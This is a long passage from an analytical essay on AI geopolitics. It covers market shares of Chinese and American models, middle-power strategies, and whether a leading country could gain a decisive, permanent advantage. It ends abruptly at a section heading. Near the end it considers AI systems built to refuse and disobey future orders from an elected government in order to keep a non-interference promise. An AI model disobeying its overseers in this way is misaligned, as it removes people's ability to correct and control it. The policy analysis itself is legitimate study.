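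None of these figures measures how many people use a model. Automated programs download the same model repeatedly, and a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Small models also inflate the totals. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known. Models that small are useful within other software, but few people would ask one for political advice.

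Traffic is a better guide to how much models are used, though the public figures cover only part of it. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* takes its headline number from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Closed models, whose makers keep the parameters secret, had about 70% of that traffic in 2025. By July 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, as 龙 reports, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. But these figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so they understate American companies' share of ordinary users, possibly by a lot.

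Price explains some of the Chinese success. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $50 for Claude Fable 5. A tax office that generated a billion tokens a month would pay $4,400 for GLM-5.2, $50,000 for Claude Fable 5, or, at the price 龙 lists, $5,000 for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. A tight budget is therefore more likely to rule out the best American models than all American models.

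By one measure, China leads in open models and Europe is ahead of the United States. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, 22 releases from five Chinese developers outranked the best open American model in late 2025. The only open model from outside China in the top 25 came from the French developer Mistral. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports these results from a Stanford analysis. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which combines several standard tests, the best Chinese open model scored 68.4 in January 2026, roughly four times the best Chinese score 18 months earlier.

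Both comparisons leave out closed models, where American companies still lead, though 凤凰网 reports that the best open models catch up with comparable closed ones within two to five months. On some tasks the gap has already disappeared, and GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a web design test. For now, the most advanced models seem to offer only a small advantage in everyday office work, so a country can adopt a cheaper model without falling far behind.

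### What a national programme can spend

The five American companies' expected capital spending for 2026 is about $1.9 billion a day. The table compares this with the size of several public and proposed programmes. The Canadian figure comes from Wang (2026), *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, and the Gulf figure from the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment*.

| Programme | Amount | Time in which the five companies spend as much |
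|---|---|---|
| Canada's national AI strategy | $1.6 billion | 20 hours |
| South Korea's planned frontier model | $3.5 billion | under 2 days |
| Public money for Europe's AI "gigafactories" | €10 billion (about $12 billion) | 6 days |
| Gulf state funds' AI and digital investments in 2025 | over $23 billion | 12 days |
| Gigafactories, with the private money Europe hopes to attract | €30 billion (about $35 billion) | 18 days |
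| Proposed joint models of allied democracies | $500 billion | nearly 9 months |

The gap is wider than the table shows for programmes that spread their money over several years. But the table also exaggerates the gap, because the companies spend only part of the money on training models, and their data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. A modest model costs far less. The five companies spend as much as the research and development budget of India's EKA-1 in under ten minutes.

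These amounts are enough to build a useful national model but far too small to put a country among the leaders. *Capability club*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, concludes that catching up with the United States or China is probably too expensive for any middle power (a sizeable country that is not a superpower) acting alone. The estimate in the last row, by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and reported by Tom Reed, comes to $125 billion a year for four years, a little less than the five companies' average of $140 billion each. So a group of rich democracies could match one leading company, provided they agreed on what to build and kept paying for it.

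### Two export drives

Both superpowers want other countries to use their technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) complained that month that American policy had mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin wants Washington to help trusted partners build sovereign AI in ways that also strengthen American technological leadership.

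The United States also leads Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains for minerals, chips, data centres and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

China relies more on models that anyone can download. Marielle Düh argues in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its own economy and abroad than about being first to build superintelligence. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members. At least 77 low- and middle-income countries have received official Chinese grants or loans for projects that use or support AI, according to a count by the American research lab AidData cited in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

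How much control a supplier keeps over an exported model's political leanings depends more on how the buyer receives the model than on which country sells it. If a ministry rents a model through a foreign cloud, the supplier decides how it answers and can change those answers with any update. This applies to Qwen on Alibaba's cloud as well as to Claude. If the ministry downloads the model, it can change many of those leanings and keep the modified version. Meta and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, so an American export package could include one.

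Perhaps few buyers use this freedom to change a model's politics. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were derived from Chinese models. But the changes included compressing them, converting file formats and adapting them to particular chips, none of which is meant to alter a model's opinions. Also, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. So although the 170,000 versions of Qwen show that people can easily alter it, we can't infer much from them about how many political outlooks its users encounter.

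### Kazakhstan between the two

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, has joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of the Chinese organisation. Both sides offer investment. Business Standard reports that the government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley", and that, according to local officials, Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

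Suppose the Kazakh government wanted an assistant to answer citizens' questions. It could rent a leading American model, which would probably give the best answers but might disappear as suddenly as Fable 5 did in June. Or it could run a version of Qwen in the new data centres. That would cost less, and Alibaba could not withdraw it, but the assistant might have Qwen's bias towards China in international disputes.

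That preference could matter a great deal in Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang. Ethnic Kazakhs are among the minorities China has detained there, and Chinese and American models differ widely on Xinjiang. Kazakh developers could test Qwen on the subject and post-train it to answer differently, but their government might prefer that they didn't, since it wants Chinese investment. A base model that the buyer can alter protects the values of whoever alters it, which in this case would be the government rather than the families of the detained.

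Language is a third influence. Many people in Kazakhstan speak Russian, and Waight and colleagues found that models tend to describe governments with little press freedom more favourably in the local language. If this holds for Russian, Kazakhs who ask about Russia in Russian might get answers influenced by Moscow's newspapers, whether the model is American or Chinese.

Kazakhstan can bargain with both sides because it has minerals and cheap electricity that they want, but Washington is trying to end such bargaining. The State Department says a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it takes a substantial part in initiatives with a rival vision for AI. According to Brookings, a draft letter that Reuters obtained in August goes further and rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The phrase does not name China, so it could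 also cover a group set up by Europe and Japan. Reuters could not confirm whether the department would send the letter.

Other buyers combine suppliers without joining both blocs. In September the Saudi company HUMAIN presented a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. HUMAIN's claim that it will own its entire system from December can be true only in the sense that nobody can take away the model parameters it has downloaded.

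### Whether values follow the supplier

Many writers assume a country that dominates the AI market will spread its values. The Atlantic Council article argues that a model carries the assumptions of the people and institutions that built it, and that a medical system based on American patients would give wrong advice in Amman. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, says buyers of military systems also take on the foreign team's design assumptions and restrictions.

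The survey evidence only partly supports this, because Chinese models share many American moral attitudes even though China didn't get those attitudes by buying American AI. The attitudes could keep spreading even if every country bought Chinese models, and a government that switched suppliers would still find them in its new system.

The opposite claim is that a seller adapts its product to each government, so one company's products may reflect many political doctrines. Internet companies have done this before. In 2006 Google launched a search engine for China that left out results the authorities had banned. AI companies could adapt more cheaply, by giving each country its own filters and hidden instructions.

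Sellers do not always comply. Google stopped censoring its Chinese results in 2010 and lost most of its business there. The Oversight Board's tests also showed that American companies differ widely in what their models refuse. Market size presumably matters as well, since a company has more to lose by refusing India than by refusing Zambia.

A direct test would ask one company's service the same questions, in the same language, from accounts in several countries. Its answers about the Thai monarchy should change for users in Thailand if the company adapts to local markets, and stay the same everywhere if its own values dominate. The Board sent all its requests from Australia, so its results cannot show which of these happens.

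Both claims may be right, but about different subjects. Governments care most about what a model says about their rulers, borders and critics, so they are likely to press for changes on those subjects. Few will pay a company to revise what its model says about friendship or careers. A dominant supplier could therefore offer models that follow different official doctrines about government but share one outlook on private life.

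If one company adapted its system for each government, some pluralism between states would survive, but it would be fragile, because the company or its home state could replace every version in a single update. It would do nothing for pluralism within a state, because the company would be adapting to the ruler's wishes rather than the citizens'. A Turkish dissident, for example, would be better off with a foreign supplier that refused to adapt.

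### Markets closed by law

China is the clearest case of political difference surviving because people have no choice. Chinese AI companies have a huge home market without their strongest American competitors, and the Communist Party can set limits on every system that most citizens can use.

Chinese AI companies would probably survive if China opened its market. They already win customers abroad on price, and their best models are close to the American ones. The Party's control over what Chinese citizens can ask would be much more vulnerable. Keeping the market closed therefore protects the Party's doctrine more than it protects a separate Chinese AI industry, and does so by giving up pluralism within China.

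The United States can unintentionally create protected markets abroad by restricting access to its AI systems. Business Standard found no sign that the brief US ban on foreign access to Fable 5 had slowed Chinese competitors. A longer ban would help developers in the countries cut off, but leave people there with fewer systems to choose from.

### Whether middle powers can keep a choice

In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would have to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China to obtain AI. *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023) replied that more countries were competing than Lee had expected. Eight years after Lee's prediction, both are partly right, because dozens of countries have national projects but most depend on foreign chips or base models. The columnist Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026)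 that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent".

Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve a real choice only if they cooperate. None of them alone can match the superpowers in chips, data centres, models and applications at once. Together, Europe, Japan and South Korea have enough capital, customers and industrial knowledge to keep some alternatives of their own. They would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, and each country would control how it used the results.

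The main instrument would be public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that to the joint project, it would receive €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. Guaranteed orders would also let companies borrow and invest before they had private customers. Brookings compares Airbus, which had firm orders and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

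Countries could have reason to act together even if they don't build a leading model. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group able to switch suppliers could get better terms from both superpowers. A threat to switch is more believable from a joint market of several hundred million people than from one country, as long as the members have working alternatives and do not make separate deals.

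Some countries may do well without a coalition. Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength, as the first international partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. But the Emirates had money and energy to offer, and still gained more access to American technology than independence from it. The claim that countries can do well only in a coalition is too strong for rich countries with something scarce to sell, but it fits most others fairly well.

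The Brookings plan would also do less for political values than for bargaining power. It focuses on robots, hospitals, power grids and other industrial uses, where political questions seldom arise, and would allow adapted American or Chinese models where they are cheap and safe. It would help pluralism indirectly, because a country that could replace its supplier would find it easier to refuse political conditions. A country that wanted models to express its own values would still have to post-train them and persuade people to use them.

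A Chinese academic cited by Wang draws a different conclusion from the same weakness. He argues that Europe's technological sovereignty may prove an "illusion", because middle powers will depend on American or Chinese technology whatever they intend. He urges Beijing to use the opening Trump has created to make its products "indispensable" to them. Because he is advising the seller, he is not a neutral source on its customers, but the spending figures support his claim for leading models and data centres. They do not show that Europe must accept either superpower's politics, since it can already download a Chinese model, run it on American chips and change many of its answers.

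Open-weight models also do little to make their developer indispensable, because customers can keep their copies and move to another developer's next release, as Singapore did when it switched from Meta's models to Qwen. If Beijing took the advice, it would need to sell things that buyers cannot copy, such as cloud services, robots and eventually chips.

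## Whether the leading country could overpower the rest

Even if dozens of national AI systems found users, one country could still end the rivalry by conquering the others or outgrowing them. Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A country with such a lead would have no serious rival, and the third claim of *AGI and Lock-in* is that an institution in that position could prevent one from ever appearing.

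A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage in three main ways. It could build weapons that nobody can resist, grow its economy until other economies hardly mattered, or develop AI systems that speed up their own improvement so much that no rival could catch up. Success in AI research would probably make the first two possible as well.

### Weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), using the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

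Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. He adds that a lead of a few months might be decisive. But three months at that speed would be worth only two and a half years, so the leader would also have to gain some ability all at once, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's army.

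Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Even a poor state can threaten unbearable damage if it can still retaliate after an attack.

*Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence would overcome this protection too. Better sensors could find submarines, drones the size of mice could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. But an attacker would need nearly everything to work the first time. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is only about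 60%. If any submarine survives, the attacker's cities depend on a missile defence that nobody has tried in war.

Nuclear deterrence will therefore probably outlast any balance in conventional weapons, though it may not survive a technological gap that keeps growing. It directly protects only a few countries. Most governments building national AI systems, including those of South Korea, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally that does.

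### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also reach dominance without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis he calls speculative. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. With AGI, a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew, and the largest economy would grow fastest. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

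An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let output Y grow according to dY/dt = 0.1Y². The growth rate is then 0.1Y, so a leader with an output of 1.0 starts at 10% per unit of time and a follower with 0.8 starts at 8%. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t), where Y₀ is initial output.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the two | Leader's share if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
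|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 60% | 56% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 78% | 56% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 96% | 56% |

The equation makes the leader's output infinite at time 10, so it can describe a real economy only for a while. Still, it shows how little warning a rival might have, since the leader's share of output rises by only four percentage points in the first half of the period. The follower reaches every level of output exactly 2.5 time units after the leader does, but as growth accelerates, that constant delay produces a larger and larger gap in output.

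Diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others, works against this. Suppose the follower can also copy some of the leader's technology, which makes up part of the difference in output in each unit of time. At the start, it has to make up 8% of the difference per unit of time to keep its share, and if it copies faster than that, the gap closes. But the rate it needs rises with its own output. If it had kept its share until time 9, it would then have to make up 80% of the difference per unit of time. Copying at a fixed rate would therefore help the follower at first, but it would later fall behind. To catch up permanently, it would have to keep increasing the rate at which it copies.

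### Davidson's conditions

Trade among other countries makes it harder for the leader to overpower them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a country needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter share cannot grow eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

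The leader would also take a temporary loss if it stopped trading, because no country makes everything it needs. Without machines from the Dutch company ASML, American companies would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before they could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead.

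To overpower the rest, the leader must stop its technology from spreading, and he finds this condition the hardest to judge. Rivals can learn from products they buy, from answers they collect from an AI model, and even from an announcement. He says that when OpenAI published a graph of how its o1 model improved with more computing time, it became much easier for others to build similar systems. American companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. For example, if German workers used instructions from American AI to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany.

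A government could block such sales only with a large, well-coordinated effort that made its own citizens poorer. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might extend their controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power in Washington and run the government with obedient AI systems. In the second case, pluralism within the United States would be lost before any other country was overtaken.

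Members of a winning bloc would have a reason to hesitate before leaving the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop them, because a shared ideology, or promises enforced by AI systems, could hold the bloc together.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would. If one did, it could make its lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay dominant even after others matched its technology.

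A company might do the same, although Davidson thinks it probably wouldn't. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. The values of its owners or managers would then spread, rather than those of any national system.

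Readers who commented on the essay disagreed with Davidson mostly about copying. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that people take apart and imitate foreign products at human speed. If the leader's industry moved 100 times faster, each product would be obsolete before anyone had copied it. A six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and he thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as invention does, since people copying a product start with more clues than its inventors had. But he conceded that a German company using Chinese AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow.

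The toy example supports Kokotajlo if rivals have only human engineers, because their copying cannot accelerate, but it supports Davidson if they have AI nearly as good as the leader's. National systems would therefore matter most for helping countries keep up with the leader, and a cheap, popular system that was two generations old would do little to help with that.

### When a lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models the same contest in more detail. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The gaps widen as better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from that use how to improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the follower's own investment narrow them. Sytsma says the leader has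 a decisive economic advantage if the gaps keep growing after its head start has ended.

When hardware is plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up AI research, whether the leading country's lead grows depends on four rates. If nothing renewed them, its lead in quality would fade at a rate a and its lead in use at a rate b. Wider use adds to the lead in quality at a rate β, and better quality adds to the lead in use at a rate ρ. The lead grows if βρ is greater than ab.

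Sytsma gives an example of each outcome. In the "scaling wall", a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625). In the "development flywheel", a and b are both 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Technology spreads almost as easily as before, but the lead grows because βρ (0.81) is now greater than ab (0.04). If a lead in AI quality does directly speed up the leader's AI research, the lead grows whatever β and ρ are.

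Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it does not always protect the follower, because a leader that spends its extra income on chips and data centres can ease its own shortage faster than a poorer rival can.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 contests, each lasting 20 years, with randomly chosen parameter values. The follower caught up, or was on course to, in about a fifth of them. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Gaps that large were more common with a 24-month head start than with a three-month one, but the lead lasted about as often in both cases.

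These shares depend on the values Sytsma allowed, so they are not probabilities. The number that determines whether a lead in AI quality feeds itself could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, and a lead feeds itself whenever that number is positive. So five-eighths of the draws, or about 2,500 contests, assumed self-feeding research from the start. The gap reached 100-fold in 1,942 of these (nearly four in five), but in only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about one in 18). In this model, how AI research works matters much more than who starts a few months ahead.

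Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Denial" meant restricting the leader's technology and hardware, and "containment" meant limiting how widely other countries used the leader's systems. The table shows how often each response kept the gap from reaching 100-fold in contests where it otherwise would have.

| Follower's response | Self-feeding research | No self-feeding research |
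|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Earlier action worked better. With self-feeding research, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. The containment results are discouraging for a country that hopes to resist a leader mainly by persuading others not to buy the leader's products.

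The model leaves out war, alliances, most trade, and the possibility that AI systems disobey their owners. It also assumes that followers imitate at a constant rate. Sytsma notes that if they imitated faster as the gap grew, the gap would in some cases stabilise at a very large size instead of growing forever. Even a country with 100 times its neighbour's income may be unable to give that neighbour orders, as is the case with North Korea's neighbours.

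### Months of lead and what they are worth

Forecasts of the American lead have a mixed record. The experts consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China was highly unlikely to catch up with the United States in producing AI breakthroughs. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to a shorter account of the RAND model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

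Estimates of the lag seem to have shrunk. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the Chinese model Yi-Large had roughly matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* put the best American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates uncertain. 凤凰网 gives a lag of two to five months for the best open models, most of them Chinese. But these estimates use different measures, compare different models, and don't cover unreleased systems.

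A lag in months is also a poor measure of power unless one knows how fast AI is improving. Sytsma cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson that recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. They think the doubling time could fall to one or two months if AI took over the research. A rival four months behind would be at a disadvantage of about 1.6 to 1 at today's rate, 4 to 1 if the doubling time were two months, and 16 to 1 if it were one month.

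Whether AI is already speeding up its own development therefore matters more than the exact lag. Anthropic argues that it is, because AI systems do a growing part of the work on their successors, and more computing power lets a company run more experiments, find better methods and use them to build better systems. On this view, a lead in chips produces a lead in methods and then a lasting lead in AI.

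The same argument also gives a reason for doubt, because if finding better methods takes large experiments, the number of chips limits how much faster research can go, even when AI writes all the code. A company might produce many more ideas and still wait weeks to test each one. The leader's rivals may also speed up, since Chinese developers have allegedly used Claude for their own research. And Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it estimates, so outsiders should want independent measurements.

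A better test would measure how long improvements of equal size take, and how much of any speed-up remains after accounting for extra chips and staff. A constant lag would not settle the dispute, because the follower in the toy example also stays a constant time behind, yet loses almost everything.

Two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one had far more computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the United States could have 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, enough to run 11 copies of a model for every one that China ran. Spying and distillation would do little to reduce this lead because it doesn't depend on secrecy.

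### What rivals can do before the lead is complete

Theft can give a rival more than copying can. *Situational Awareness* argues that someone could pass on the most valuable research ideas in an hour-long phone call, and that China could steal the parameters of an AI system able to do research and start improving it. Both are possible now because thousands of people work on these systems. Kokotajlo expects theft to become much harder once AI does the research, since few humans would know the secrets and the AI systems could guard them. If he is right, a rival's best chance to steal comes before the leader automates its research.

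Rivals can also withhold things the leader needs. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors and electronics, and it restricted exports of some of them in 2025. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML could refuse a poor offer from the first company to build superintelligence, wait six months and make a deal with the second. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could hire away ASML's engineers, buy from its suppliers or take over the company. Davidson thinks this would take the leader many months, which may be its entire lead. Withholding works best if several suppliers act together. It gives countries such as the Netherlands influence that they don't get from their own AI models.

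The last reply is to threaten force. Aschenbrenner expects governments to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy develops impenetrable defences. Such a threat could in principle preserve the balance. If each power knew that its rivals would attack to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, it might stop short of one or agree to share the results.

For this to work, the rivals would have to see the lead coming, have the means to destroy or disable enough of the leader's computers, and convince it that they would accept the risk of war. All three are doubtful. In the toy example the shares hardly change until late, and much of the important progress would be in software, which satellites can't photograph. A leader could spread its data centres over many countries or put them underground. A threat to start a nuclear war over another country's research programme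 might also be hard to believe until the danger was obvious, and by then it could be too late.

Fear of losing can also make governments reckless. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage as dangerous in itself, because it drives an all-out race. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry to recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient.

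Missile submarines were one such development, because a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack did not have to fire them at the first alarm. Similarly, a country that could keep its essential services running through a cyberattack and still retaliate would have less reason to panic when a rival announced a breakthrough. Some countries that cannot build a leading model could achieve this resilience. It would not protect them indefinitely from a rival whose lead kept growing, but it would give them time to copy, bargain and find allies.

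### The case for a lead by democracies

If one side may win, it matters which side it is. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. He supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and trusts societies that can correct their mistakes. He therefore wants democracies to win so that values stay plural. He also argues that a lead of about two years would let democracies slow down at dangerous moments to make sure their AI systems were safe.

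Anthropic has a more limited goal, an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. To get there, it wants stricter enforcement of chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It expects the contest to continue without a finish line. In its preferred scenario, China cannot match the newest American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese companies sell abroad only to a few autocracies. In the other scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China uses them more widely at home and sells cheap systems to much of the world.

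Automated repression is a real danger, but the contest that Anthropic describes seems unlikely to continue. Anthropic says that advantages in computing power compound, and in its preferred scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028. If that is right, a 24-month lead would keep growing, and the policy would lead toward decisive advantage even if nobody intended it. Anthropic would also profit from most of the measures it recommends.

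A lead shared by democracies also differs from a lead held by the United States alone. If a bloc of democracies won together and each kept enough power to refuse the others' demands, Japanese, French and American ways of governing would all survive. But if the United States controlled the chips and the models, its allies would depend on its goodwill almost as much as its enemies would.

### Whether any winner would leave other values alone

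Pluralism between states would arguably end no matter which country won. A country that can defeat all the others can also decide which of their differences to tolerate. Even a tolerant winner would want to stop others from building dangerous AI, so it would have to inspect data centres everywhere and keep the most powerful systems for itself. Other states might keep their constitutions and religions, but they could no longer defend them.

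Winning could also change the leading country's politics. Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with unusually strong central control, and a coup is one way to get it. A democracy that spent years guarding secrets, restricting trade and preparing for war might be less democratic by the end. Its voters could also elect a government that breaks an earlier promise to leave other countries alone. If each new government had a 2% chance of doing so, and elections came every four years, the chance that at least one would break the promise within a century would be about 40%. The 2% is invented to show how small risks add up when no other country can resist.

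These arguments give reason to fear a winner, but they do not prove that it would impose its values. After the Second World War, the United States had great influence over both Japan and Britain but used it very differently. American officials drafted a new constitution for defeated Japan, while the United States lent billions of dollars to a British government that was nationalising coal mines and railways. A winner might leave others alone because it valued their independence, because controlling them brought no benefit, or because its own citizens objected.

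*Situational Awareness* proposes restraint of this kind. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and other adversaries and promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accepted limits on dangerous weapons and AI. China might well accept, having no better choice. The Communist Party could then keep governing as it does now, so pluralism between states would survive, but the people of China would gain no new freedom.

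It would be hard to make such a promise last. The winner could let other powers keep enough weapons and computing power to resist it, but that would give up its decisive advantage. Or it could instruct its AI systems to refuse any future order to interfere. To keep the promise, those systems would have to disobey an elected government and interpret the promise faithfully for generations. This same ability to preserve a set of values makes lock-in possible, although here it would serve a rule that protects other people's values.

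## What happens to values if the rivalry lasts

The rivalry might also have no winner. Nuclear weapons might keep the great powers from conquering one another, and technology might spread fast enough to stop the leader from outgrowing the rest. The world would then keep several AI systems and several governments for a very long time. Its political values could still narrow or freeze. Competition might make the rivals alike, each government might close its own society to change, or the rivals might make peace on terms that nobody could later revise.

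### Imitation under pressure

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competing states grow alike because no authority stands above them. Each has to protect itself, and a state that ignores a rival's better methods risks defeat. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other powers copied its general staff. Waltz thought the same pressure affected how states behave toward one another. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 with contempt for ordinary diplomacy, but in 1922 they attended a conference in Genoa and signed a treaty with Germany because they needed trade and partners.

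This better explains what states do to survive than what they believe. Japan borrowed heavily from Germany when it rebuilt its army and wrote its 1889 constitution. But the constitution based the government's authority on an unbroken line of sacred emperors, which no European power could have claimed. Japan's official doctrine became more distinctive even as the country became more like its rivals in the ways that mattered in war.

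During the Cold War, several scholars predicted that the American and Soviet systems would converge. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin expected both societies to become a mix of the two. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen observed in 1961 that communist governments were starting to use prices and bonuses, while Western governments were planning and taxing more. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that technology was the cause, because building a modern aircraft takes years of planning by large organisations of specialists, whoever owns the factory. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov hoped for convergence because he thought it would make nuclear war less likely.

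Four decades of nuclear rivalry gave the United States and the Soviet Union similar missiles and spy agencies, but their systems of government never converged. Soviet reforms in 1965 gave factory managers more freedom and rewarded profit, but the Communist Party lost enthusiasm for reform after 1968, when reformers in Czechoslovakia loosened one-party control and the Soviet Union sent in tanks to stop them. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia held competitive elections for a time and then returned to authoritarian rule, while China adopted markets and kept its one-party state.

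This history counts against the idea that rivalry alone makes political values converge. It is less reassuring about diversity, because one of the two systems disappeared. Waltz's theory allows for that outcome, since competition can reduce variety by ruining the states that fall behind as well as by leading the others to copy their rivals.

### Why AI could make imitation go further

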